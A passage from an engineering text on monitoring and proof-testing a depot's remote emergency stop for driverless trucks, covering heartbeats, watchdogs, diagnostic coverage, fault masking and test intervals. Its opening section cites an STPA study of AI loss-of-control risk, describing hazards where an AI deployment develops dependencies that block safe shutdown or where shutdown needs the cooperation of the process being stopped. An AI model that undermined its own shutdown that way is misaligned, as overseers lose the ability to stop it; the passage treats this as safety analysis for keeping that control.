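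Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a generic AI company that uses software agents to write code. They list a deployment with dependencies that prevent safe shutdown as one hazard, and derive three requirements from it. The deployment must not have such dependencies. If any arise, they must be detected and the ability to shut down restored before the system continues safety-relevant work. If harm has already occurred, the system must be stopped by other means.

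All of these apply to the depot. No software release may make stopping depend on the login service. If one does, a check must reveal it, and the trucks must park until someone has fixed the dependency. The control room can also stop the whole fleet by switching off the heartbeat transmitter, which makes the trucks brake. Detecting such dependencies matters most once a system is in service, because an update can reintroduce one that the original designers removed.

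Carlucci and colleagues also list ways in which a correct stop command can fail. A confusing screen may lead the operator to send it to the wrong target, or it may have to wait for another person or system to relay it. In another of their scenarios, shutdown requires the cooperation of the process being shut down. The depot's radio stop has this flaw, since it works only if the drive computer acts on the command, and a misbehaving drive computer may be the reason for the stop. Wiring the radio unit directly to the motor relay would remove this dependence.

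The study worked from public documents, used a language model to draft about 250 scenarios before condensing them, and did not confirm that the hazards occur in practice. Other analysts would probably draw up a somewhat different list. STPA is therefore more useful for identifying what to check than for estimating how likely each failure is.

### The monitoring table

The depot can now set out how it would learn of a hidden failure in each link of the radio stop.

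| Link | Hidden failure | Revealing signal | Check | Threshold | Deadline for reacting | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Nobody on duty has the right to stop trucks | Access rights of the operators on duty | Compare with the rota at each shift change | Fewer than two operators with stop rights | Before the old shift leaves | Shift manager |
| Control device | Worn stop key does not register | Console's record of key presses | Press the key in test mode at each shift change | One missed press | Before the console takes charge of trucks | Control room operator |
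| Signal path | Stop commands arrive late or not at all | Heartbeats sent through the same queue | Continuous, on each truck | 0.25 s without a heartbeat | At once; the truck brakes by itself | Network engineer |
| Logic | Drive computer discards stop commands | Its reply to a harmless test command | Hourly and after every update | No correct reply within 0.5 s | One truck: end of its trip. Several: at once | Software engineer |
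| Actuator | Brakes too weak for a full load | Deceleration in a hard stop | Weekly, with a loaded trailer on wet ground | Below 3 m/s² | Before the truck's next trip | Maintenance manager |
| Safe state | Welded relay keeps the motor powered | None while the truck is driving | Full-path test | Any motor voltage 1 s after the truck halts | Before the truck's next trip | Maintenance manager |
| Monitor | Checking program has stopped or misses faults | Its own heartbeat and its response to a planted fault | Heartbeat continuous; planted fault daily | One minute of silence or one missed fault | One hour | Safety engineer |

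The heartbeat timeout comes from the time budget. If the radio link fails just as the console sends a stop command, the truck brakes only when the timeout expires. With a timeout of 0.25 s, it still stops within 7.9 m. A timeout of 1 s would cause fewer needless stops, but the truck could travel 11.7 m before stopping.

In *HALO*, Harder, Kulkarni and Behl (2025) explain how they made such choices for a driverless race car. The car stops if satellite positioning data is missing for 0.5 s, because at 40 m/s it covers 20 m in that time, the farthest they felt safe driving on estimates. But they allow 10 s without a heartbeat from the pits, long enough to pass through gaps in radio coverage, and at the same speed the car travels 400 m in that time. In a yard where people walk about, it would be better to fix the coverage or keep trucks out of the gaps.

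The deadline depends on how many trucks have the fault. If one truck runs an eight-hour shift with a dead radio stop, there is about a 0.05% chance that someone will need the stop. If all 50 stops are dead, the chance is about 2.3%. One truck can reasonably finish its trip, but a fault across the fleet calls for immediate action. The person responsible must have the authority to order that action, or nobody may act on the alarm, as happened with the work order at Fort Totten.

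### Failures that no signal reveals

Harder and colleagues published a similar table for their car, listing each signal and its monitor. The table lists "None" as the monitor for the joystick's emergency shutdown command, although a heartbeat covers the joystick's radio link. This matters because if the program that passes commands to the brakes crashes, the car cannot stop gently, and the team has to shut off the engine with the joystick or a signal from race control.

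Often the best response to an empty cell like this is to redesign the part so that it produces a signal. The depot could replace the motor relay with one that has a second contact mechanically linked to the main one, so that the truck's electronics can detect when the main contact has stuck.

If a redesign costs too much, a full-path test can reveal the failure, but only on the day of the test. The European Union's regulation requires manufacturers to make safety functions testable by the user, where applicable, and to supply any special equipment needed for testing, so the depot should ask for both before it buys the trucks.

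Some tests are too dangerous to run. If the brakes failed during a trial with a full trailer on the steepest ramp, the truck could crash into the loading dock. The depot may accept this gap in testing, but it should record why, who accepted it, what protects people in the meantime (such as a ban on walking below the ramp), and when someone will review the decision.

### Why the monitor belongs in the table

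A monitor that raises no alarms may have found no faults, or it may have stopped working. On the race car, the program that watches the other programs sends a heartbeat of its own, and another program stops the car if that heartbeat disappears. But Harder and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes the monitors work. A program can send a heartbeat and still miss the fault it is meant to find.

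To test for this, a depot engineer can plant a fault once a day by setting a parked truck to ignore the test command, then check whether the alarm reaches the person named in the table. The monitor should also run on a different computer from the fleet software, or one crash could disable both the stop and the check on it. The control room's display should show when each check last finished, because a "no faults found" result may be a week old. The Washington metro had a program that could identify lost trains, but the superintendent responsible found no record that anyone had run it.

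## Checking the channel continuously

Several checks in the monitoring table run automatically while the trucks are working, so they can catch an aerial that breaks the morning after a full-path test. Each check compares a signal with its expected value, hourly or many times a second, and triggers a reaction when the two differ.

### Heartbeats and the choice of timeout

Each truck brakes when its heartbeat timer runs out, whether the transmitter has died, the aerial has broken or the fleet server has crashed, without anyone having to identify the fault first.

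The hard part is choosing the timeout. Radio links lose some messages even when nothing is broken, so a short timeout stops trucks whose links work, while a long one lets a truck drive further after its link fails. Suppose the control room sends ten heartbeats a second and each has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. If trucks brake after three misses in a row, the chance of a false stop at any given heartbeat is 0.01³, or one in a million. With 864,000 heartbeats a day, each truck averages about 0.9 false stops a day.

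If trucks brake only after five misses, the chance of a false stop falls to 0.01⁵, and the whole fleet makes one about every 230 days. But at 5 m/s, a truck travels 2.5 m before it detects the loss, instead of 1.5 m.

| Heartbeats per second | Misses before braking | Time to detect a dead link | Distance at 5 m/s | False stops in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 s | 1.0 m | about 4,300 a day |
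| 10 | 3 | 0.3 s | 1.5 m | about 43 a day |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 s | 2.5 m | one every 230 days |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 s | 1.25 m | one every 116 days |

The depot's 8-metre stopping limit requires a timeout of 0.25 s or less. At ten heartbeats a second, only the two-miss setting is quick enough, but it would make the yard unworkable. Doubling the rate appears to solve the problem, since five misses then take 0.25 s.

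Radio losses are rarely independent. A truck that drives behind a stack of steel containers loses every message until it comes out. If that takes 0.6 s and happens once a minute, the average loss is still 1%, but with the five-miss setting the truck stops every time, or 1,440 times a day. The calculation for independent losses at ten heartbeats a second gave one false stop per truck in about 32 years. Doubling the heartbeat rate doesn't help, because the same gap then blocks 12 heartbeats instead of six.

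Milder clustering also causes many false stops. If the average loss is still 1% but each lost heartbeat has a 50% chance of being followed by another, a truck that brakes after five misses in a row makes about 270 false stops a day at ten heartbeats a second.

Before choosing a timeout, the engineer should therefore spend a few weeks recording how long the gaps last and where they occur. If the long gaps are all in one corner of the yard, a second aerial there is better than a longer timeout everywhere. The trucks could also slow down in that corner, since a truck moving at 1 m/s travels only a metre during a one-second gap.

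Default settings from other vehicles may not suit the yard. Autoware's *system_error_monitor*, part of an open-source package for self-driving vehicles, declares an emergency when a required input has been missing for 1.0 s. A yard truck travels 5 m in that time. By default, the monitor also lets the vehicle return to normal as soon as the emergency clears. With that setting, a depot truck at the edge of radio coverage would stop and start repeatedly, so the depot requires a stopped truck to stay still until somebody resets it.

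### What a heartbeat leaves unproved

A heartbeat shows only that the link carries heartbeats. After the faulty update, the truck would still ignore a stop command.

The depot can narrow this gap by putting the stop command into the heartbeat. Each message then contains a field set to either "run" or "stop", and a truck may move only while it keeps receiving fresh messages set to "run". If an update drops this type of message, all 50 trucks halt within a second and staff call the programmers.

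The drive computer could still mishandle the value "stop", which operators send only once every two years on average. The hourly test command in the monitoring table checks for this. It follows the same route as a real stop, and the drive computer replies with the action it would have taken. But the computer doesn't take that action, so the test can't show that the relay opens or the brakes hold.

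### Protecting each message

A timer that accepts any heartbeat can easily fail to detect a lost connection. Suppose a faulty network switch keeps repeating the last message it received, which was set to "run". The truck's timer never runs out, although the control room has lost contact with the truck.

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, lists the faults that designers should expect. The network may repeat, lose, insert, reorder, corrupt or delay a safety message, or mix it up with ordinary traffic. The sender therefore adds information that lets the receiver recognise these faults.

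A sequence number goes up by one with each message. The truck compares each number with the previous one, so it rejects the repeated message from the faulty switch. But if an overloaded network delivers every message three seconds late, the numbers still arrive in order, and the truck can't detect the delay from them. It can detect the delay from a time stamp, by comparing the time of sending with its own clock. This requires the sender's and truck's clocks to agree. If the truck's clock is two seconds slow, a message that is two seconds old looks new.

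The sender calculates a checksum from the message, and the truck repeats the calculation to detect corruption. With an eight-bit checksum, about one randomly garbled message in 256 will still pass, so safety protocols generally use longer checksums or add further checks. Hauke and colleagues describe test rules that assume one bit in a hundred arrives wrong. Even at that error rate, undetected message errors may account for no more than 1% of the dangerous failure rate allowed for the whole safety function.

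A truck that finds a fault in a message discards it and counts it as missing, and if this continues, the timeout applies the brakes. None of these measures helps if the message was already wrong when the console sent it. For example, if the operator selects truck 17 but the console addresses truck 18, truck 18 receives a valid command.

Time stamps also let the depot see a link getting worse. The time budget allows 0.2 s for the radio. If heartbeats near the north gate took 0.05 s in March and take 0.15 s in June, the stop still works, but an engineer should find out what has changed. Each truck can record the delay and signal strength along with its position, and notify maintenance staff when either drifts past a set level.

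Signal strength alone can be misleading. Interference from a neighbour's transmitter may block even a strong signal. Readings taken in the control room also measure only the signal coming from the truck, while a stop command has to travel to the truck.

### Watchdogs and supervised programs

Even a message that arrives intact is useless if the program that should read it has frozen. A watchdog is a separate timer that forces a safe reaction unless the program resets it in time. If a depot truck's drive computer freezes, it stops resetting the watchdog, which then cuts the motor power.

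A watchdog can miss a failure because a program can reset it without doing its job. Programmers sometimes put the reset in a small routine that runs on its own schedule and can continue after the main program has hung. Hauke and colleagues list a simple watchdog as detecting 60% of dangerous failures in the logic, and 90% if it also checks that the program carries out its steps in the right order.

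AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that writes software standards for cars, defines such checks as algorithms in its *Specification of Health Monitoring* (2024). Programmers place checkpoints in the code, and the program reports to a monitor each time it reaches one.

Alive supervision counts how often a repeated step runs. Suppose the drive computer should check for a stop command every 10 ms. The monitor should then receive ten reports in each 0.1 s and might accept nine or eleven. A count outside the permitted range raises a failure counter by one, and a good count lowers it by one. The monitor reports a failure only when the counter exceeds a set tolerance, so that an isolated bad count doesn't trigger one. But if a program fails every other check, the counter will never exceed a tolerance of one, because each good count cancels the bad one before it.

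Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints. For the depot, these could be the arrival of a stop command and the order to brake, with the 0.1 s from the time budget as the maximum. The monitor records a failure as soon as the maximum has passed, even if the system never reaches the second checkpoint. Deadline supervision also has a minimum time, since a step that finishes too quickly may have skipped some of its work.

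The clock starts only when the program reaches the first checkpoint. If the programmers place that checkpoint after the point where the faulty update discards the stop command, the program never reaches it, so the clock never starts and no deadline is missed. They should place it where the message enters the truck.

Logical supervision checks the order of the checkpoints against a map of permitted steps. A stop command might go from "received" to "checksum verified" to "command identified" to "brakes ordered". If the program jumps from "received" straight to "command identified", the monitor records a failure. But the map must also permit the program to discard messages it doesn't recognise. After the faulty update, the program doesn't recognise the stop command, so it would discard the command by a permitted route and the monitor would record no failure.

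According to AUTOSAR, if a program has only one checkpoint, the monitor can detect only whether the program runs at the right times. Checkpoints at every branch can also reveal when the program takes a wrong branch, but they make the configuration large and complex. After a failure, the response can range from notifying an error handler to restarting the whole control unit. A truck needs to brake before it restarts its drive computer, because nothing will be controlling it during the restart.

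### Comparing two channels

Designers can also build two channels that do the same job and check each other. *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026) describes such a system, built as a master's project at Chalmers University of Technology with support from Volvo Group. Both channels run on one chip, but they use different kinds of processor and differently written software, so a single programming mistake is less likely to disable both. Each channel reads the stop button and determines independently whether to stop.

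Every 5 ms, each channel sends the other a short message with a sequence number, a pattern that changes with that number, a checksum, and its own status, including whether it is requesting a stop and whether its self-tests have passed. If no valid message arrives for 30 ms, or if the two channels disagree for that long, the receiving channel enters an error state that lasts until someone resets it. The 30 ms limit allows for small differences in when the channels read the button. Each channel has a watchdog timer that restarts the channel if the channel doesn't reset the timer for 50 ms.

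When the channel detects a fault and enters its error state, it withdraws both its "healthy" signal and its stop request. A brake controller that checked only for stop requests would then receive the same value as in normal driving, so the controller also has to treat a missing "healthy" signal as a reason to stop.

To test the comparison, Wen and Tan disconnected each of one channel's two inputs in turn, then used software to make each of its two "healthy" signals fail. The other channel entered the error state in all four cases, and reversing the roles gave equivalent results. These results are good evidence that the channels detect and respond to a disagreement. They are weaker evidence that the memory and processor self-tests work, because most of the software commands set the fault flag directly, without the self-test having to detect a fault. Wen and Tan tested the check on stored program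 code better by altering the calculated checksum, and the channel detected the mismatch.

Comparing the two channels can't reveal a fault that affects both in the same way, such as a disturbance in a shared power supply. Under ISO 13849-1, designers score their precautions against such common-cause failures, and the pass mark is 65. Wen and Tan estimated 80 points for their design, but 25 of those points are for protection against electromagnetic interference, which they expected a finished product to have and did not test on the prototype. Without those 25 points, the design would score 55 and fail.

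The comparison also covers only the two channels' decisions. The prototype switches indicator lamps instead of a vehicle's brakes, and nothing measures whether its outputs carry out those decisions.

### Test pulses and feedback from the actuator

When an output has kept a truck's motor relay closed for six hours, its transistor may no longer be able to switch off, but the voltage is the same whether it can or not. The electronics can test the transistor by switching the output off for about a millisecond, too briefly for the relay to open, and measuring whether the voltage drops.

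If the first switch fails to cut the power, a second one must. Hauke and colleagues give no credit to a check that detects a fault if nothing can then stop the machine in time.

Test pulses also reveal a wire that has shorted to the supply voltage. They don't reveal when a stop button's two wires have chafed and touch each other, letting current bypass the button, because a closed button also connects them and the pulse looks identical. They also don't show whether the relay's contacts have welded, because the pulse is too short to move them.

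The depot needs the relay with the linked second contact to check the channel continuously. The drive computer compares that contact's position with the last command it sent, and if the relay should be open but isn't, it keeps the truck parked. Hauke and colleagues list the diagnostic coverage of this kind of direct monitoring as 99%, the highest value in the standard's table.

That figure assumes the relay opens often enough to be checked. While the truck is driving, the check can't distinguish a welded relay from a working one, because both are closed. The comparison takes place dozens of times a day if the software cuts the motor power at every loading bay, but weeks may pass without one if the truck only idles there. For two-channel systems with relay outputs, Hauke and colleagues cite a minimum of one test a month at the highest of the standard's five performance levels and one a year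 at the next level down.

Measuring the final result covers more of the channel, but it can hide a fault in a redundant part. Suppose two relays in series cut the motor power and a wheel sensor confirms that the truck has stopped. The sensor would give the same reading if one relay had welded shut, because the other would still cut the power. Each relay therefore needs its own feedback contact. A pressure sensor also leaves a gap, because it can confirm that air has left the brake cylinders but can't show whether worn linings still grip.

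### How one stop button can hide a fault in another

The depot could add a second wire loop to each truck. Each stop button would have two contacts, one in each loop, and a safety controller would check that the loops always open and close together.

Suppose one contact in the front button welds shut. When a worker presses the button, only one loop opens. The truck stops, and the controller detects the mismatch and blocks a restart. The worker releases the button, finds that the truck won't start, and tries the other buttons in case one of them is stuck. Pressing and releasing the rear button opens and closes both loops, as in a healthy circuit, so the controller clears the fault. The truck then drives off with a front button that will do nothing if its remaining contact also fails.

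Engineers call this fault masking. It can also prevent the fault from showing in the first place. If someone has already pressed the rear button, both loops are open, so pressing the front button changes neither.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), which adopts an international technical report, analyses the problem for guard doors whose switches are wired in series. It limits the share of dangerous failures that a designer may claim to detect. That share must always be below 99%. In the simplified method, it must be below 90% for five to 30 doors that people rarely open, and the designer may claim no detection if people open two or more of the doors more than once an hour.

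When emergency stops are in series, a worker can clear a fault by pressing the buttons one after another, and may try this when a truck won't restart. The Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions fault-finding as a foreseeable cause of masking. *Fault masking*, a trade-press article, argues that stops in series are unlikely to lose coverage because people rarely press two at once or use them every hour. That is a fair point about buttons pressed together, but it doesn't rule out masking by pressing them in sequence.

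The depot can avoid the problem by connecting each button to its own input on the controller, or by buying buttons that monitor themselves. If rewiring costs too much, it can at least program the controller to store any disagreement until a mechanic has examined the truck.

### Calculating diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. For the radio stop on one depot truck, the rates per million hours could be as follows.

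| Part | Automatic check | Dangerous failures | Detected | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Heartbeat | 70 | 69 | 1 |
| Drive computer | Watchdog and test command | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Motor relay | None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Brakes | Air pressure sensor | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The checks detect 90 of the 100 dangerous failures per million hours, so the coverage is 90%. The ten that stay hidden equal the rate of one per 100,000 hours used earlier for the depot. Over a year, the checks reveal about 39 dangerous failures across the fleet and leave about 4.4 hidden.

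The table weights each part's coverage by its failure rate. The final draft of *Safety of machinery*, a technical report on failure calculations that ISO published in March 2026, does the same. A plain average of the four parts' coverage would be only 63%, because it would give the relay as much weight as the radio link, which fails far more often.

The share of failures that remains hidden matters more than the coverage percentage. If the depot fits the relay with a feedback contact that detects 99% of its failures, total coverage rises only from 90% to 94%, but hidden failures fall by 40%, from ten to about six per million hours.

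Designers rarely measure coverage and usually take a value for each kind of check from the standard's table instead. Wen and Tan averaged 99% for inputs, 99% for outputs, and 90% or 80% for logic, depending on the channel, which gave 96% for one channel and 93% for the other. They based the output figure on the comparison between channels, although nothing reads the outputs back. If an assessor counted output coverage as zero for that reason, the averages would fall to 63% and 60%.

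Designers also cannot add up the coverage of several checks. Hauke and colleagues point out that two tests that each find 60% of failures might together find 90%, or only 60% if they find the same ones.

A check must also run often enough to find a fault before someone needs the stop. For single-channel systems, Hauke and colleagues consider it sufficient to test 100 times as often as demands occur, and testing 25 times as often raises the probability of failure by only about 10%. Each depot truck needs a radio stop once every two years, so a weekly test would be enough, and the hourly test command is more than enough.

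ISO's method, like the depot's hourly failure rate, leaves out systematic failures, so you can't tell from 90% coverage whether the checks would catch the next faulty update.

### Monitoring the monitor

If the program that sends the hourly test commands crashes, every radio stop still works, but ISO counts the loss of a test channel as a dangerous failure. Without the tests, up to 17 drive computer failures per million hours would go undetected at the depot in addition to the usual ten, so hidden failures could build up at nearly three times the normal rate.

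A monitor can also keep running and report good health for the wrong reason. AUTOSAR notes that a programming error or memory fault in the watchdog software may prevent a restart that the watchdog should have forced. All results also start out as "correct", so if no supervision is active in the current operating mode, the monitor finds no failures and the watchdog does not force a restart. A configuration mistake that switched off every check would therefore look the same as a healthy program.

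The depot can guard against this by counting completed checks as well as failed ones. If 50 trucks should have answered a test command in the past hour and the program has recorded only 12 answers, something is wrong even though no truck has failed its test. Similarly, Autoware marks a required diagnostic as stale if no update arrives for one second.

The daily planted fault shows whether the program can recognise a fault, but the alarm must also reach someone. To check that it does, the depot can send a test alarm every hour by the same route as a real one, through the message server and the mobile network to the duty engineer's phone. The phone confirms receipt to a timer on a separate computer. If no confirmation arrives for 70 minutes, the timer sounds a bell in the control room. Since a test alarm is due every hour, a missing one reveals a program that has stopped, a full mailbox or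 an outdated phone number for the engineer.

The phone should handle most of these messages silently. An engineer who had to dismiss 24 test alarms a day would soon dismiss real ones too, as the Washington metro's controllers became used to their thousands of weekly alarms. But one test alarm per shift should ring out loud and require the engineer to answer, because a phone with its sound off can still confirm receipt of an alarm that nobody hears.

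The timer can also fail, and a second timer to monitor it would have the same problem. The depot can instead use a green lamp in the control room that stays lit only while the timer keeps sending a signal. The shift manager checks that the lamp is lit before taking over. Hauke and colleagues consider it inefficient to invest much more in the reliability of test equipment than in that of the safety equipment it checks. For single-channel systems, the standard's simplified method allows the test equipment to fail dangerously up to twice as often as the channel it tests.

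## Testing the whole path: how, how often and under what conditions

Each depot truck still develops ten failures per million hours that its automatic checks don't detect, including every motor relay that welds shut while the truck is driving. Finding these failures requires a test of the full path, from the operator's key press to the safe state. Standards call a periodic test like this a proof test.

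A truck can stop on command even if its brakes are weak or one of its two relays has failed, so the value of a stop test depends on how the testers carry it out.

### The procedure

The testers should plan for the stop to fail. They take the truck out of traffic, tell the control room and close off a straight lane. They also program the truck to halt by itself 50 metres beyond the test point in case the stop command fails.

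Testers decide in advance what counts as a pass. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, advise chemical plants to write down the expected action, the expected response time and the permitted tolerance. They also want a senior engineer to try each written procedure on the real equipment first, because some steps may be impossible.

An operator on duty then stops the truck as they would in an emergency, using the real key on the console. If a technician instead sends the command from a laptop plugged into the radio mast, the test does not check the key, the console or the operator's access rights.

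The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes a shortcut of this kind at BP's Texas City refinery. Technicians tested a high-level alarm every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. In 2005 the alarm did not sound when liquid overfilled the equipment, and an explosion followed. Investigators found a defect in the float that had probably disabled the alarm. The manufacturer recommended testing the alarm by raising the liquid level, which would have shown whether the liquid could lift the float.

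The testers should reproduce the conditions in the depot's requirement, with the truck travelling at 5 m/s on wet ground and pulling the heaviest permitted trailer. They measure how far the truck travels after the stop is pressed, which must not exceed 8 metres. They check that the motor loses its voltage within a second of the truck halting and that the parking brake holds. Then they send a drive command. The truck should not move until somebody resets it.

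The testers keep the measurements as well as the pass or fail result. If truck 12 stops in 7.1 metres in March, 7.4 in June and 7.7 in September, it has passed all three tests, but its stopping distance is increasing and it will probably fail in the winter. Green and Bell recommend looking for such drift from test to test.

Redundant parts need separate tests. Suppose the depot fits each truck with a second motor relay in series with the first, so that either can cut the power, and each relay welds shut four times per million hours. If the testers only pressed stop and watched, about 13 of the 50 trucks would have one welded relay and no backup after five years of yearly tests. To find the welded relays, a technician holds one relay closed while the operator presses stop, then repeats the test with the other. Finally, they test with both relays free, because two parts that work alone can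 still interfere with each other, as happened on the Deepwater Horizon.

The testers try the stop and record the result before anyone repairs, cleans or adjusts anything. If a mechanic oils a sticking brake valve before the test and the truck passes, the record shows a working stop, although the truck may have driven for weeks without one. Even a practice press can free a sticking valve, so the testers record the result of the first press. For any fault, they should also record whether the stop would have worked in a real emergency.

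The depot can use these records to check its assumed failure rate. At that rate, it expects complete tests to find about 4.4 hidden failures a year across the fleet. If they find nine, an engineer should suspect that the true rate is higher, since the chance of finding nine or more at the assumed rate is only about 3.5%.

After that, a mechanic makes any repairs and removes whatever the testers added, such as the wire that held a relay closed. Left in place, that wire would be a hidden failure, so a second person checks the truck against a list, and the operator stops it by radio once more before it returns to work.

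The measuring instruments need checks too. Green and Bell advise rechecking any equipment tested with an instrument found to be faulty during calibration.

### How the interval affects the risk

Suppose a test has just shown that a truck's radio stop works, and hidden failures occur at a steady rate λ. The chance that the stop has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while that number is small. It rises in an almost straight line from zero after one test to λT just before the next, where T is the interval between tests. The average height of that line is half its final height, so:

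average PFD ≈ λT/2

Put another way, a fault begins on average halfway between two tests and stays hidden for the other half of the interval.

At the depot's rate of one hidden failure per 100,000 hours, testing once a year (every 8,760 hours) gives an average PFD of 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.044. With 25 demands a year, about 1.1 stops would fail each year on average.

| Complete test | Average PFD | Failed stops a year | Average time between injuries |
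|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.15 | 3.7 | 5.4 years |
| Yearly | 0.044 | 1.1 | 18 years |
| Monthly | 0.0037 | 0.09 | 220 years |
| Weekly | 0.0008 | 0.02 | 950 years |

Weekly tests also produce 300 successful stops in six weeks, which real demands would take 12 years to provide.

The formula is accurate only if the failure rate is steady, which is not true of brake linings near the end of their life. λT must also be small, and Green and Bell use 0.1 as the limit. With yearly tests at the depot, λT is 0.088, and the formula gives an average PFD of 0.044 when the exact figure is 0.043. With a test every five years, λT would be 0.44, and the formula would give 0.22 when the exact figure is 0.19.

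The formula also requires that the test find every hidden failure, that a truck that fails stay parked until a mechanic has repaired it, and that demands be no more likely just before a test than just after one. It leaves out faults that real demands reveal between tests, which makes it slightly pessimistic. Counting them would lower the yearly figure to about 0.037.

More seriously, λ leaves out systematic failures such as the faulty update, so the depot needs to test after every change as well as on a schedule. *Maintaining the STO function*, from the motor-drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, tells users to test the STO function, which removes a motor's torque, at least once a year and also after every change to the safety system and any maintenance work.

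The depot can also spread its tests evenly through the month, so that one of its 50 trucks is due about every 15 hours. If it instead tests all of them on the first of the month and a faulty update arrives on the second, the next scheduled test is four weeks away.

### Tests that miss some failures

Test coverage is the share of hidden failures that a test reveals. Suppose the depot tests an empty truck on dry ground each month. The test finds dead radio links, drive computers that discard commands, and welded relays, but it misses brakes too weak for a full load. Brakes account for two of the ten hidden failures per million hours, so the coverage is 80%.

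The failures that the monthly test misses stay hidden until a complete test. If the coverage is c, the partial tests come at interval T₁ and the complete tests at interval T₂, Green and Bell give the average as:

average PFD ≈ c × λT₁/2 + (1 − c) × λT₂/2

With a complete test every five years, the first part is 0.003 and the second is 0.044. The total, about 0.047, is no better than with one complete test a year, although the depot would run 60 tests in five years instead of five.

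| Testing programme | Average PFD | Failed stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| Partial monthly, complete every five years | 0.047 | 1.2 |
| Partial weekly, complete every five years | 0.044 | 1.1 |
| Complete yearly | 0.044 | 1.1 |
| Partial monthly, complete yearly | 0.012 | 0.3 |
| Partial daily, complete monthly | 0.0008 | 0.02 |

Running the partial test four times as often barely helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the brakes. Running the complete test every year instead of every five years cuts the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by three quarters.

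The 80% is an estimate, and engineers can easily set it too high. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for British inspectors, lists common reasons why tests miss failures. Testing would destroy some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Testing others would expose workers to pressure or toxic materials, and some cannot undergo the usual test while the plant is running. Some faults have no direct test, and some test methods are too weak, for example because they do not test redundant channels separately.

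A test of one part can still be worthwhile if it is quick enough to repeat often. Notified bodies, the organisations that assess machines under European Union law, recommend such a test for servo-driven press brakes, which bend sheet metal. Where the stopping time matters for safety, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) call for a brake test at every power-on and every change of operating mode. The machine must also repeat the test after at most one hour of single strokes or eight hours of automatic work. If the machine tests the brake while standing still, somebody must show that a pass also guarantees the worst-case stopping time.

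Each depot truck could run a similar test in the morning by applying its brakes and pushing against them with the motor. That would reveal badly worn linings. But brakes that hold a stationary truck may not stop a loaded one from 5 m/s within the limit, so before relying on this test, the depot would have to compare its results with those of moving stops on several trucks.

Ordinary stops can also serve as tests. The trucks park every evening anyway, so an operator can park them with the radio stop instead of the usual parking command. This adds almost no work and tests everything from the key to the relay. Combined with a complete monthly test, it gives the same PFD as a complete weekly one.

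Operating the stop regularly can also trigger checks inside the equipment. According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Requirements for operation*, one of its drives runs its advanced diagnostics only when the signal at the stop input changes. Users must therefore operate the stop at least once every 12 months at performance level (PL) d of ISO 13849-1, and at least once every 24 hours at PL e, the highest level.

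Real emergencies are less useful as tests, because nobody chooses the load or the speed.

### What testing costs

Tests cause wear. A hard stop with a full trailer wears down the brake linings and strains the coupling. Testing does much more damage to some overrides. According to the CSB, cutting a drill pipe can damage the blades of a blind shear ram, so crews normally test the ram with no pipe in it, which doesn't show whether the blades can cut.

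Tests also take time. At half an hour each, yearly tests of the fleet take 25 truck-hours a year, monthly tests 300 and weekly tests 1,300. If the depot kept a truck working while a technician had its radio stop disconnected, testing would add 0.5/T to the average PFD, with T in hours, because the stop would be unavailable for half an hour in every interval. The interval with the lowest average PFD would then be about 13 days. Daily tests would give a PFD of 0.021, far worse than monthly tests.

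The third drawback of testing is that mistakes can happen when the system is restored afterwards. Suppose one test in 1,000 ends with a wire or a software setting that leaves the stop disabled until the next test. This adds 0.001 to the average PFD whatever the interval, because more frequent tests create more mistakes but also find them sooner. The PFD hardly changes with yearly testing, but with weekly testing it more than doubles, from 0.0008 to 0.0018. If one test in 100 ended this way, even daily tests could not bring the PFD below 0.01. For a depot that tests weekly, ending each test with a confirming stop that caught nine mistakes out of ten would lower the PFD more than testing twice as often.

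### The intervals recommended for machinery

Hauke and colleagues cite test intervals of a month at PL e and a year at PL d for two-channel systems. *Emergency Stop Proof Test*, a plan for testing an observatory's stop buttons, quotes the same intervals from ISO 14119. That standard sets them for cases where only a manual test can reveal accumulated faults. It covers interlocks, such as the switch that stops a machine when someone opens a guard, but not emergency stops.

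*Proof test interval*, a page from an equipment manual, cites a recommendation from the European notified bodies that gives the same intervals. The recommendation applies to two-channel systems with electromechanical outputs, and the manual mentions emergency stop buttons among the typical devices. The interval depends on the level the risk assessment requires, not the level the equipment achieves, so fitting better relays does not change it. The notified bodies' *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2024) still listed this recommendation, but their May 2026 list for the new Machinery Regulation does not include it.

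These intervals are based on redundancy. One of two contacts can weld shut without any visible effect, and a test should find that fault before the second contact fails. The depot's radio stop has a single channel, so the first fault disables it. It also fails at least ten times as often as PL d allows. With yearly tests, about one stop in 23 would fail, so the depot should calculate its own interval.

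ISO 14119 also recommends that the control system prompt for each test when it is due and stop the machine if the test fails or is not done. The observatory's engineers found no fixed interval for simpler systems and chose to test every button at least once a year. They split the work into smaller tests because there are so many buttons.

### Deepwater Horizon before the explosion

Many plausible tests would have missed the wiring faults and flat batteries in the Deepwater Horizon's deadman. Each of its two control pods contained two computers, each with its own 9-volt battery. Each computer controlled one of the two coils on the pod's valve for closing the blind shear ram, and a 27-volt battery in the pod powered both coils. Any one of the four computers should have been able to close the ram.

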